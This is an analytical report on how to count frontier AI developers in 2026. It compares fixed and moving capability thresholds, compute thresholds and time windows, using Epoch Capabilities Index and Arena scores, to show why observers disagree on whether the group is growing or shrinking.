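# Is the Group of Frontier AI Developers Widening or Narrowing?

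## What would count as widening or narrowing

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains its own frontier models. In *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, chips and firms, credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the world's most powerful systems. During 2026, some observers concluded that this group was growing and others that it was shrinking. They were often looking at the same firms, and they disagreed largely because they counted different things.

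### How a developer makes a frontier model

Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, which are mathematical functions whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest reported models have had about a trillion parameters for three years, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, though the leading labs have stopped reporting parameter counts.

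In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits an enormous body of text into fragments called tokens, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in response to each error. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens in runs that can last more than 100 days.

Post-training then turns the raw model into something people can use. Staff train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, drew wide attention to this phase in January 2025 with its R1 model. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), DeepSeek's method compares groups of the model's own answers against fixed rules, so it doesn't use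 labeled data.

All this usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e) by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Developers can rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of theirs. They also need people who know how to run such a project. These people are so scarce that Mark Zuckerberg, recruiting for Meta in 2025, made top researchers enormous pay offers and hand-delivered soup to them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

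Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute can also be calculated from the hardware and training time. For example, 16,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform the same number of operations in about 65 days. When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's test scores, but these estimates can't be used as an independent check on capability because they are based on measurements of it.

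An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, which is a weaker condition than being open source. Of the 102 notable models of 2025 in the data that Stanford HAI uses, 81 were released without their training code and only four with fully open code. Downloading a model also doesn't make someone a frontier developer. A United Nations scientific panel pointed out in November 2026 that countries can gain AI capability by adapting open-weight models without building frontier models themselves, as the Chinese state news site 新华网 reported in *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Capability could spread to a hundred countries this way without increasing the number of frontier developers.

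### Two scales for capability

Any claim about who is near the front needs a scale, and single tests wear out. Once the best models all score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by fitting many tests together, 59 benchmarks and 264 models in Epoch AI's current version. The statistical method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one behind many school examinations. Each model gets a capability *C*, each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

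1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. Because the benchmarks cover overlapping sets of models, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, those models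 are further behind than their scores suggest.

The other common scale comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the chess formula, a model that leads another by *g* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of the votes between them. A model with a 25-point lead should therefore win about 54% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

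### Three groups under one name

People use "frontier developers" for at least three different groups.

Some people use "frontier developers" to mean those that have reached a fixed past level, such as a model as good as GPT-4 was in March 2023 or a training run above 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reaches this level stays in the group, so the group can only grow unless developers merge or close.

Others use "frontier developers" to mean those close to the current leader. That threshold rises with every new record, so a developer can improve all year and still drop out of the group.

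A third usage covers the developers that can pay for the next largest training run, however good their current models are. It can include firms that a count based on closeness to the leader would miss. In March 2026, such a count would have left out Meta, whose best model scored 1,335 on Arena, 168 points behind Anthropic's. By the week of November 16 to 22, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth at 1,511, only 16 points behind the leader, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Meta had been spending heavily to catch up. The spending may not fully explain its progress, but few other firms that far behind could have afforded to try.

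An invented example shows how much the three counts can differ. Six developers, A to F, each have a capability score and a budget for one training run.

| Developer | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Can spend, year 1 | Can spend, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 160 | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| B | 142 | 157 | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| C | 138 | 153 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| D | 130 | 149 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
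| E | 128 | 146 | $0.3 billion | $1 billion |
| F | 120 | 141 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the past level is 140, two developers have reached it in year 1 and all six have in year 2. If a developer counts as close to the leader when it is within eight points of the best score, A, B and C qualify in both years, so the count stays at three. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in year 1 and $6 billion in year 2, four developers can afford it in year 1, but only A and B can in year 2.

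So the group of frontier developers has tripled, stayed the same or halved, depending on the measure, even though every developer in the table became better and richer. Small changes in score would also alter the middle result. If C had scored 151 in year 2 instead of 153, the group close to the leader would have shrunk to two, and if D had scored 152, it would have grown to four.

Which count matters depends on the purpose. A regulator whose rules start at a fixed amount of compute needs to know how many developers have passed that threshold, and Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any such threshold will grow at an increasing rate. Competition depends on how many sellers offer something close to the best. An agreement between developers, for example to slow down or share safety tests, has to cover everyone who could soon take the lead, including firms that have money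 but no leading model yet.

### The developers in December 2026

In the United States, OpenAI's newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's is Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's is Gemini 4 Neon. Meta has Muse Wonder, and SpaceX, which absorbed the lab xAI, makes the Grok models. Epoch AI believes that these five had more computing capacity than any other AI developers in 2025 and 2026. China's list is longer and includes Alibaba with Qwen4-Max, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) with GLM-5.4, Moonshot AI with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent with Hy4, as well as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Baidu. Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral AI, whose best model was 87 Arena points behind the leader in March 2026. Newcomers keep arriving. Three large Chinese firms from other parts of the technology industry have begun building language models from scratch, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race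 Is Just Getting More Crowded*. In November, the American startup Thinking Machines released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) places it far below the frontier.

Even the leader can differ from test to test. Google held the top three places on Arena in the week of November 16 to 22, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527. A few days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and called Gemini 4 Neon "still overrated". GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer's distance from the leader therefore means little unless both the leader and the test are specified.

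### The case that the group is widening

Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who chair the Stanford survey, wrote in April 2026 that leading models are now "nearly indistinguishable from one another". The supporting figures come from Arena, where Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Fewer than 25 points separated the top four developers, against roughly 97 a year earlier. The leader's expected share of votes against the fourth-placed developer had fallen from about 64% to about 53%.

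That is a large change in the distance between developers, but it doesn't show how many belong to the group. In the same survey's chapter on research and development, Stanford HAI reports that frontier systems are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". These findings can both be true, because a few firms can draw level with one another without any others joining them.

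The convergence may also be smaller than it appears. Arena records which answer a visitor prefers, and when both answers are good enough for the visitor's question, the vote is weak evidence of which model would do better at a week of engineering work. The Stanford survey itself cites a criticism by Singh and colleagues that developers may gain rank by adapting to the platform.

The other prominent forecast of widening is Katja Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House. Bego argues that the AI industry, which the United States and China now dominate, may become multipolar because of rising defense budgets, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces, governments' wish to depend less on foreign technology, and the chance that investors lose patience with frontier spending. The last reason bears most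 directly on the frontier. If investors moved money from the largest projects to cheaper open models, the leaders would slow down and more developers would be close behind.

Most of the forecast, however, concerns how AI spreads through the economy and what it is used for. Chatham House treats these as separate races from the one to build the most advanced AI, and expects smaller countries to gain mainly in them. It accepts that the United States and China remain firmly ahead at the frontier, and describes its conclusions as speculative. The world could have many more national AI industries, some of them incompatible with each other, without having more frontier developers than it does today.

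### The case that it is narrowing

On June 30, 2026, researchers and company heads met in San Francisco for a one-day event called Open Frontier. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the search company Perplexity, opened it by warning that the frontier is closing (Heath, 2026, *The AI frontier is closing*). Throughout the day, participants returned to the worry that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs. Earlier that month, Konwinski had described the eventual result as "feudalism with better branding", in which two or three companies own the basic resource and everyone else rents it (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*).

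*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes two separate complaints. The first is that training a new version of a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and universities that produced much of the underlying science cannot keep up. The second is that a few firms decide who may work with the best models and on what terms. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy, since withdrawn, that allowed the company to silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Fifteen frontier developers could restrict access just as much as three, so evidence of secrecy does not by itself show that the group is shrinking. Konwinski also has a cause to promote, having committed $100 million to open AI research through the Laude Institute, which convened the meeting.

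Epoch AI expects something similar, based on estimates of who uses the chips. In May 2026 it estimated that the five American developers with the most compute were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so concentration was still limited. But OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's deliberately simple illustration, two firms hold 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's compute triples. Their share grows by a third annually and passes 80% after five years. Epoch AI stresses that two years of data are too few to establish a stable trend, but it still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to consolidate the market because their revenue lets them buy a growing part of the supply.

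These forecasts do not contradict the Stanford figures for 2026, since the forecasts are about chips and the Stanford figures are about scores. They do conflict over later years. If capability goes to whoever has the most compute, fewer firms will eventually be close to the leader as fewer can afford to compete. But compute can continue to concentrate without that effect if a poorer developer can reproduce the leader's results within months. The usual evidence for this second view is DeepSeek's R1, which was five Arena points behind the best American model in February 2025. Meta's return to the top four supports the first view.

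## Choosing a threshold and counting the developers above it

Whether DeepSeek or Meta belongs in the group usually depends on the threshold. People use four kinds: a fixed level of capability, a distance from the leader in capability, a fixed amount of training compute, and a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. The two capability thresholds alone give counts from two to fourteen developers when applied to the August 2026 scores.

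### Four kinds of threshold

A fixed capability threshold is a score that stays put, such as GPT-4's. Let *B* be the best score that any of a developer's models has reached by a given date, and let *K* be the threshold. The developer counts if

*B* ≥ *K*.

This test suits questions about what a given level of ability makes possible. If a model as good as GPT-4 is good enough for a certain kind of office work or fraud, then the number of developers past GPT-4's score is the number of independent sources of that ability, no matter how far ahead the leader is.

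Barring mergers, the number of developers that have ever passed *K* cannot fall, because *B* is a maximum over a growing list of models. The count can therefore rise even while every follower drops further behind the leader. Its growth is informative only in how fast it happens and which developers it adds.

A fixed threshold can also be higher than any developer has reached. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the institute that maintains the ECI. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard the institute sets for its employees, so the count is still zero if *K* is set at that standard.

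A moving threshold follows the leader. If *L* is the highest *B* of any developer and *d* is the distance allowed, a developer counts if

*B* ≥ *L* − *d*.

This count can fall, and it suits questions about competition, such as whether a customer unhappy with the leader can switch to a comparable model.

A developer's distance from the leader can be measured in points or in months. A developer is "within six months" if its best score at least matches the leader's score of six months earlier. When progress speeds up, the same gap in points represents fewer months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year. A ten-point gap therefore represented twenty months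 of progress in 2023 but represents less than nine months today.

The other two thresholds use training compute, *C*, instead of scores. A fixed compute threshold, such as *C* ≥ 10^25 FLOP, appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts but can measure a model's capability score only afterwards. As with a fixed score threshold, the number of developers that have crossed it never falls.

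A relative compute threshold counts a developer if its largest training run used at least some fraction, say one tenth, of the compute of the largest run by anyone. It shows which developers are keeping up with the growth in project size. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and the largest run with a published estimate since then used about 24 times as much, so the threshold rose by the same factor.

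### The count

The count uses Epoch AI's table of ECI scores as of September 1, 2026, which lists each model's organization, release date, score and 90% uncertainty interval. Counting developers for a given month starts with finding each organization's best score among models released by the end of that month, then subtracting each of these scores from the highest one. Google and Google DeepMind count as one developer, as do Microsoft and its research arm.

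By definition, a frontier developer trains its own models, and this requirement changes one cell in the table. Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 was 9.4 points behind GPT-4 at the end of 2023, but it was Meta's Llama 2 with further training, so the count excludes Stability AI.

In the table below, the 8-point and 10-point columns list only the developers that each band adds to the narrower band on its left. The last column gives the running total of developers that have reached GPT-4's score of 126.2, followed by the names of the new ones.

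| End of | Top score | Within 5 points | Within 8 points | Within 10 points | Ever at GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | 126.2 | 1: OpenAI | 2: Anthropic | 5: Mistral, 01.AI, Google | 1: OpenAI |
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | 6: DeepSeek, Meta | 8: Microsoft, Mistral | 3: Anthropic, Google |
| Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 1: OpenAI | 2: Google | 4: Anthropic, DeepSeek | 9: DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral |
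| June 2025 | 147.5 | 3: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 6: DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba | 6: none | 9: none |
| Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2: OpenAI, Google | 3: Anthropic | 6: xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 11: Moonshot, Z.ai |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI | 3: Google | 5: Alibaba, Meta | 13: MiniMax, Nvidia |
| Aug 2026 | 162.5 | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI | 8: Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta | 8: none | 14: Thinking Machines |

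The last column rises from 1 to 14, which was bound to happen once other developers caught up with a model from March 2023. The other columns rise and fall, so the trend they show depends on which two dates are compared, which is the subject of the next section.

These figures are minimums. The index covers a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and some serious developers have no model that qualifies. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have no scores. Xiaomi's large MiMo models appear without scores in an earlier version of the table. Amazon's only scored model, Nova Pro from December 2024, is just below GPT-4 at 123.9. The count could also miss a specialist laboratory, because a model that is very good at one thing may get a low general score.

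### Every threshold at one date

The table shows where all fourteen developers stood at the end of August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | 90% interval | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.4 |
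| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 147.2–151.9 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 | 14.7 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 141.1–144.8 | 19.4 |
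| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 20.0 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 131.0 | 125.3–132.4 | 31.4 |

Widening the band from 5 points to 5.5 doubles the count from two developers to four. The count rises to six at 6.5 points and eight at 7.5, then stays there until Z.ai becomes the ninth at 10.5. From the same fourteen numbers, someone who chose a five-point band would report two frontier developers, while someone who chose eight points would report eight.

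Looking at the list before choosing *d*, and avoiding a value with several developers close to it, partly solves this problem. In August 2026, two developers led, six were between 5 and 7.5 points behind, and the rest were further back. Any threshold between 7.5 and 10 points gives the same count. But the gaps in the list move over time, so a threshold that falls in a gap at one date may separate developers with similar scores at another.

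A fixed threshold can count developers that are far behind the best models. Microsoft, at the bottom of the table, qualifies because of one small model, Phi-4, which dates from December 2024 and now trails the leader by 31 points. The lower end of Phi-4's interval is below GPT-4's score, so it may not have passed at all. It is fair to count Microsoft when asking who can supply GPT-4's level of ability, but Phi-4's score is irrelevant to who is competing with Anthropic and OpenAI to build the best model.

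Measuring the gap to the leader in months instead of points changes the list again. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex held the top score, 156.2. By the end of August, five developers had matched it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. xAI fell short by 0.07 points. The two counts differed much more at the end of 2024. Only OpenAI was within five points of the top, because its o1 model had just jumped far ahead, but six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI) had matched the top score from six months earlier. When a leader makes a sudden leap, the count in points falls sharply even if the followers are only a few months behind, and it recovers once they make the same leap.

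Only the leaders have scores for late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the ECI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points and was closer to the frontier than any Google model since February. Google was 3.9 points behind in March according to the September scores, so by October it was almost certainly back within the five-point band, which makes the strict count at least three.

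A second index has the same names at the top. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. This index uses a different scale from ECI, so the gaps between scores can't be compared directly.

### How firm a place in the group is

With a threshold of five points, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer in June 2025, when it was 4.5 points behind the leader, but not in December, when it was 5.1 points behind. The scores are not nearly precise enough to show that it crossed the threshold. In June, the 90% interval for its best model runs from 140.9 to 144.5, and the leader's from 146.0 to 151.3. December's intervals are between four and five points wide.

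If the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a rough calculation puts the chance that Anthropic was truly within five points at about 60% in June and 48% in December. Under a simple count, this small change appears as Anthropic leaving the group.

The same calculation can replace the count. For August 2026, adding up each developer's chance of being within five points of Claude Fable 5 gives nearly four developers, where simple counting gives two. Moonshot's chance is 48%, Google's 44%, Alibaba's 32% and xAI's 28%. The assumption that the errors are independent probably isn't quite right, and if they tend to move together, the true figure is closer to two. Even so, an expected count is more stable than a list of names that changes whenever a developer crosses the threshold by a tenth of a point.

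New data can also change the scores of old models that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. This has a large effect on the counts. The earlier version of the table, which runs to June 2026, puts five developers within eight points of the leader that month and eight within ten. The September version puts three within eight points and five within ten for the same month.

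| June 2026 | Points behind, earlier version | Points behind, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| xAI | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Alibaba | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Z.ai | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Moonshot | 9.9 | 11.5 |

Three developers dropped out of the ten-point group without anyone releasing a model. GPT-5.5 Pro also lost the lead to Claude Fable 5, going from 0.3 points ahead in the earlier version to 0.8 points behind in the September version. A comparison between two dates should therefore take both counts from the same version of the table, since a count published in 2025 and one published in 2026 may differ only because of refitting.

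The intervals are also narrower in the later version. For the four models in the Anthropic comparison, they went from 8–10 points wide to 4–5. The later version probably leaves out uncertainty about the scale itself, which affects all models, because it gives no intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the scale, while the earlier version did. If so, the narrower intervals are the better guide to the gap between two developers, since an error common to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

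Moving thresholds are probably a little too high because they depend on the leading model's score. The leader is the model with the highest of many uncertain scores, so luck is more likely to have raised its score than lowered it. The other models therefore probably look a little further behind than they are.

A general score averages over differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. These gaps would not move either developer out of a five-point band, but a follower whose scores vary as much across fields could easily be inside the band for one field and outside it for another.

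### Who has ever held the top score

The strictest threshold counts only developers whose models have held the highest ECI score. Eighteen models held it between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 1, 2026. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. The later record-holders (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra) also come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

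Time at the top is even less equal than the number of models.

| Developer | Models that led | Days in the lead | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,020 | 81% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 16% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3% |

GPT-4 accounts for 352 of OpenAI's days in the lead. No later model has led for 100 days, and Epoch AI puts the median lead since then at about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5 accounts for 84 of Anthropic's 208 days, but it leads GPT-5.5 Pro only in the September version of the scores.

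This count doesn't require choosing a distance, and it comes to three in both versions of the table. But it relies on point estimates, and two other developers came very close. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 146.9 against 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Grok 4 Heavy, released a day later, has no ECI score, so we can't tell from the table whether xAI led for a few weeks. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024.

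A looser rule would count any developer whose interval's upper end reached the leading score at the time. This rule admits xAI and Meta, but also Alibaba, because the index measures its Qwen3-Max imprecisely, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. That is a reason not to rely on the looser rule either. A fair summary is that three developers have led and that two more, xAI and Meta, have been close enough for measurement error to hide a brief lead.

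### How compute picks out different firms

xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, took about 4.2 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as much. The two models score 147.1 and 146.6 in the same table, which is a tie for any practical purpose. A capability threshold would nearly always put both developers in or leave both out. A compute threshold anywhere between those two figures admits xAI and excludes DeepSeek.

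The Grok 4 figure is uncertain, but a second pair of models, with firmer estimates, also differs in compute by a factor of over a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, used about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and scores 137.6. DeepSeek's update of its V3 model, released the following month, used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 137.1. The Grok 4 estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of many tens to invalidate the first comparison.

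Ranking models by compute is unreliable even within one company. GPT-5 scores twelve points higher than GPT-4.5, although the speculative estimate of its compute is about a sixth as large. This matters for counting developers because a developer's best model may not be the one from its largest training run.

The two kinds of threshold can be compared at the end of 2023, when developers disclosed more than they did later. The largest run was GPT-4's, so a relative compute threshold of one tenth was 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Four developers in the table had passed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had built Falcon-180B. The ten-point capability band contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and 01.AI. The compute threshold does not measure model quality, so it included the Technology Innovation Institute, although Falcon-180B was more than 14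 points behind GPT-4. It left out Mistral and 01.AI, which were within ten points on runs roughly thirty times smaller than GPT-4's.

Six developers in the table pass a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP over the whole period: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Google, which has twice held the top score, is missing only because the table has no compute estimate for any of its Gemini models. DeepSeek is missing because its V4-Pro model, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, falls 3% short, which is well within the error of such an estimate.

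Gaps in disclosure make the method unusable for 2026. The models from that year with compute estimates come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Nvidia, and all are open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from published weights, and developers who publish weights often report the number of training tokens too. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the compute. Developers of closed models publish neither, so the missing estimates are concentrated among the developers most likely to have made the largest runs.

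At least one developer surely trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, although the table shows none. Nine developers have scored models from that year with no compute estimate: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The data alone are consistent with any count from zero to nine, or ten if DeepSeek's estimate is slightly low.

A relative threshold is harder to apply, because the threshold itself is also unknown. The largest run with any estimate is still Grok 4's from July 2025. If some developer has since made a run ten times larger, a threshold of one tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and even OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would fall below it. If no developer has made a larger run than Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and both xAI and OpenAI are well above it.

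## Choosing the time window

In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the number of developers within ten points of the leader rose from four to eight between December 2024 and August 2026. The number within five points fell from four to two between June 2024 and June 2026. Swapping the two start dates removes the first trend and reverses the second. The ten-point group had eight developers in both June 2024 and August 2026, and the five-point group grew from one to two between December 2024 and June 2026.

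The end date matters as much. If the first comparison stops in June 2026 instead of August, the ten-point group grows only from four to five.

Such cases are not unusual, and someone who favors one answer can nearly always find a year that supports it. Month-end counts from January 2024 to August 2026 give 20 windows of exactly one year. The ten-point group grew in ten of them, shrank in seven and stayed the same in three. The five-point group grew in seven, shrank in ten and stayed the same in three.

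### How one release empties the group

On December 16, 2024, eight developers were within ten points of the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini. The next day OpenAI released o1, which scored six points higher, and Microsoft, xAI, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral fell out of the ten-point range even though their models had not gotten worse. The group within five points shrank from three developers to OpenAI alone.

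The group refilled slowly because each follower had to release a better model. DeepSeek was back within ten points after nine days and within five after about a month, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought the five-point group back to three in late February. The ten-point group didn't reach eight again until the end of September 2025, and by then DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had replaced Microsoft, Meta and Mistral.

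Even a small rise in the record can shrink the group. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record by only 2.3 points on March 5, 2026, but it cut the ten-point group from eight to four because several developers were already nearly ten points behind. By April 20 the group was back to eight. Alibaba and Moonshot had returned, and Z.ai and Meta had replaced DeepSeek and MiniMax. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro cut the group to five.

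So the count falls suddenly and recovers gradually, and a window that runs from a low point to a high point will show growth even if nothing lasting has changed. The doubling at the start of this section was measured over such a window, which begins two weeks after o1's release and ends in August 2026. By then the record had not moved since June 9, and six followers (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, xAI and Google) had all released their best models within four weeks. Comparing high points shows no growth, since the ten-point group reached eight in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and never exceeded it.

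December 2026 is a risky end date for the same reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the record ECI score charted on the website Globaia is now 174. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from its September data, pointed to about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Refitting may account for part of the difference, but the increase still looks unusually large. OpenAI quickly responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong lists alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Developers that release models less often will look further behind until their next releases.

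### How long leaders have led

GPT-4 held the top spot in Epoch AI's list for 352 days. The longest leads after that were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the median lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the short leads as a sign that competition has become much fiercer, and reports that the lead has "changed hands 17 times".

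The top score passed from one model to another 17 times. On the September scores, eight of those changes were one OpenAI model passing another, and nine were one company passing another. Measured by company rather than by model, the median completed lead since GPT-4's is 78 days instead of seven weeks. OpenAI's leads from September 2024 were much longer, at 200, 216 and 180 days, interrupted by Google for only 16 and 23 days. OpenAI held the top score 94% of the time from September 12, 2024, to June 9, 2026.

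Globaia, using later scores, counts 12 changes in which lab held the record, up to the record of 174. Most of the additional changes probably came after June, as OpenAI and Anthropic took turns setting the record with GPT-6 Astra and several new Claude models.

Short leads are good evidence of competition at the top, but poor evidence that the number of competitors has grown. GPT-4 led for almost a year before another model passed it, and no lead since has lasted as long. But two companies that overtook each other every month would produce shorter leads than ten companies that each released a model every two years, and only three companies have held the top score.

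The length of a lead also depends on how often developers release small updates. GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's lead with a score only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The latest change of leader is also uncertain. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's next analysis of leads, in July, named GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader, but the September refit returned Fable 5 to first place.

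### Points, months and the change of pace

Long windows are also difficult to use because the frontier sped up. In Epoch AI's analysis of scores from December 2021 to December 2025, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. To find the date of the change, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 record-setting models, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

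The speed-up is fairly certain. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the statistical test. The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI's other method, which separates reasoning models from the rest, places the change in September 2024.

If a follower is *g* points behind and the record rises by *r* points a year, the gap in months is

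12 × *g* / *r*.

An eight-point gap therefore equaled about 11.5 months of progress at the old pace and equals about 6.2 months at the new one. Using Epoch AI's intervals for the two rates, the range is 9 to 16 months before the change and 5 to 7 months after it, so conversions for recent years are much more reliable than those for 2023.

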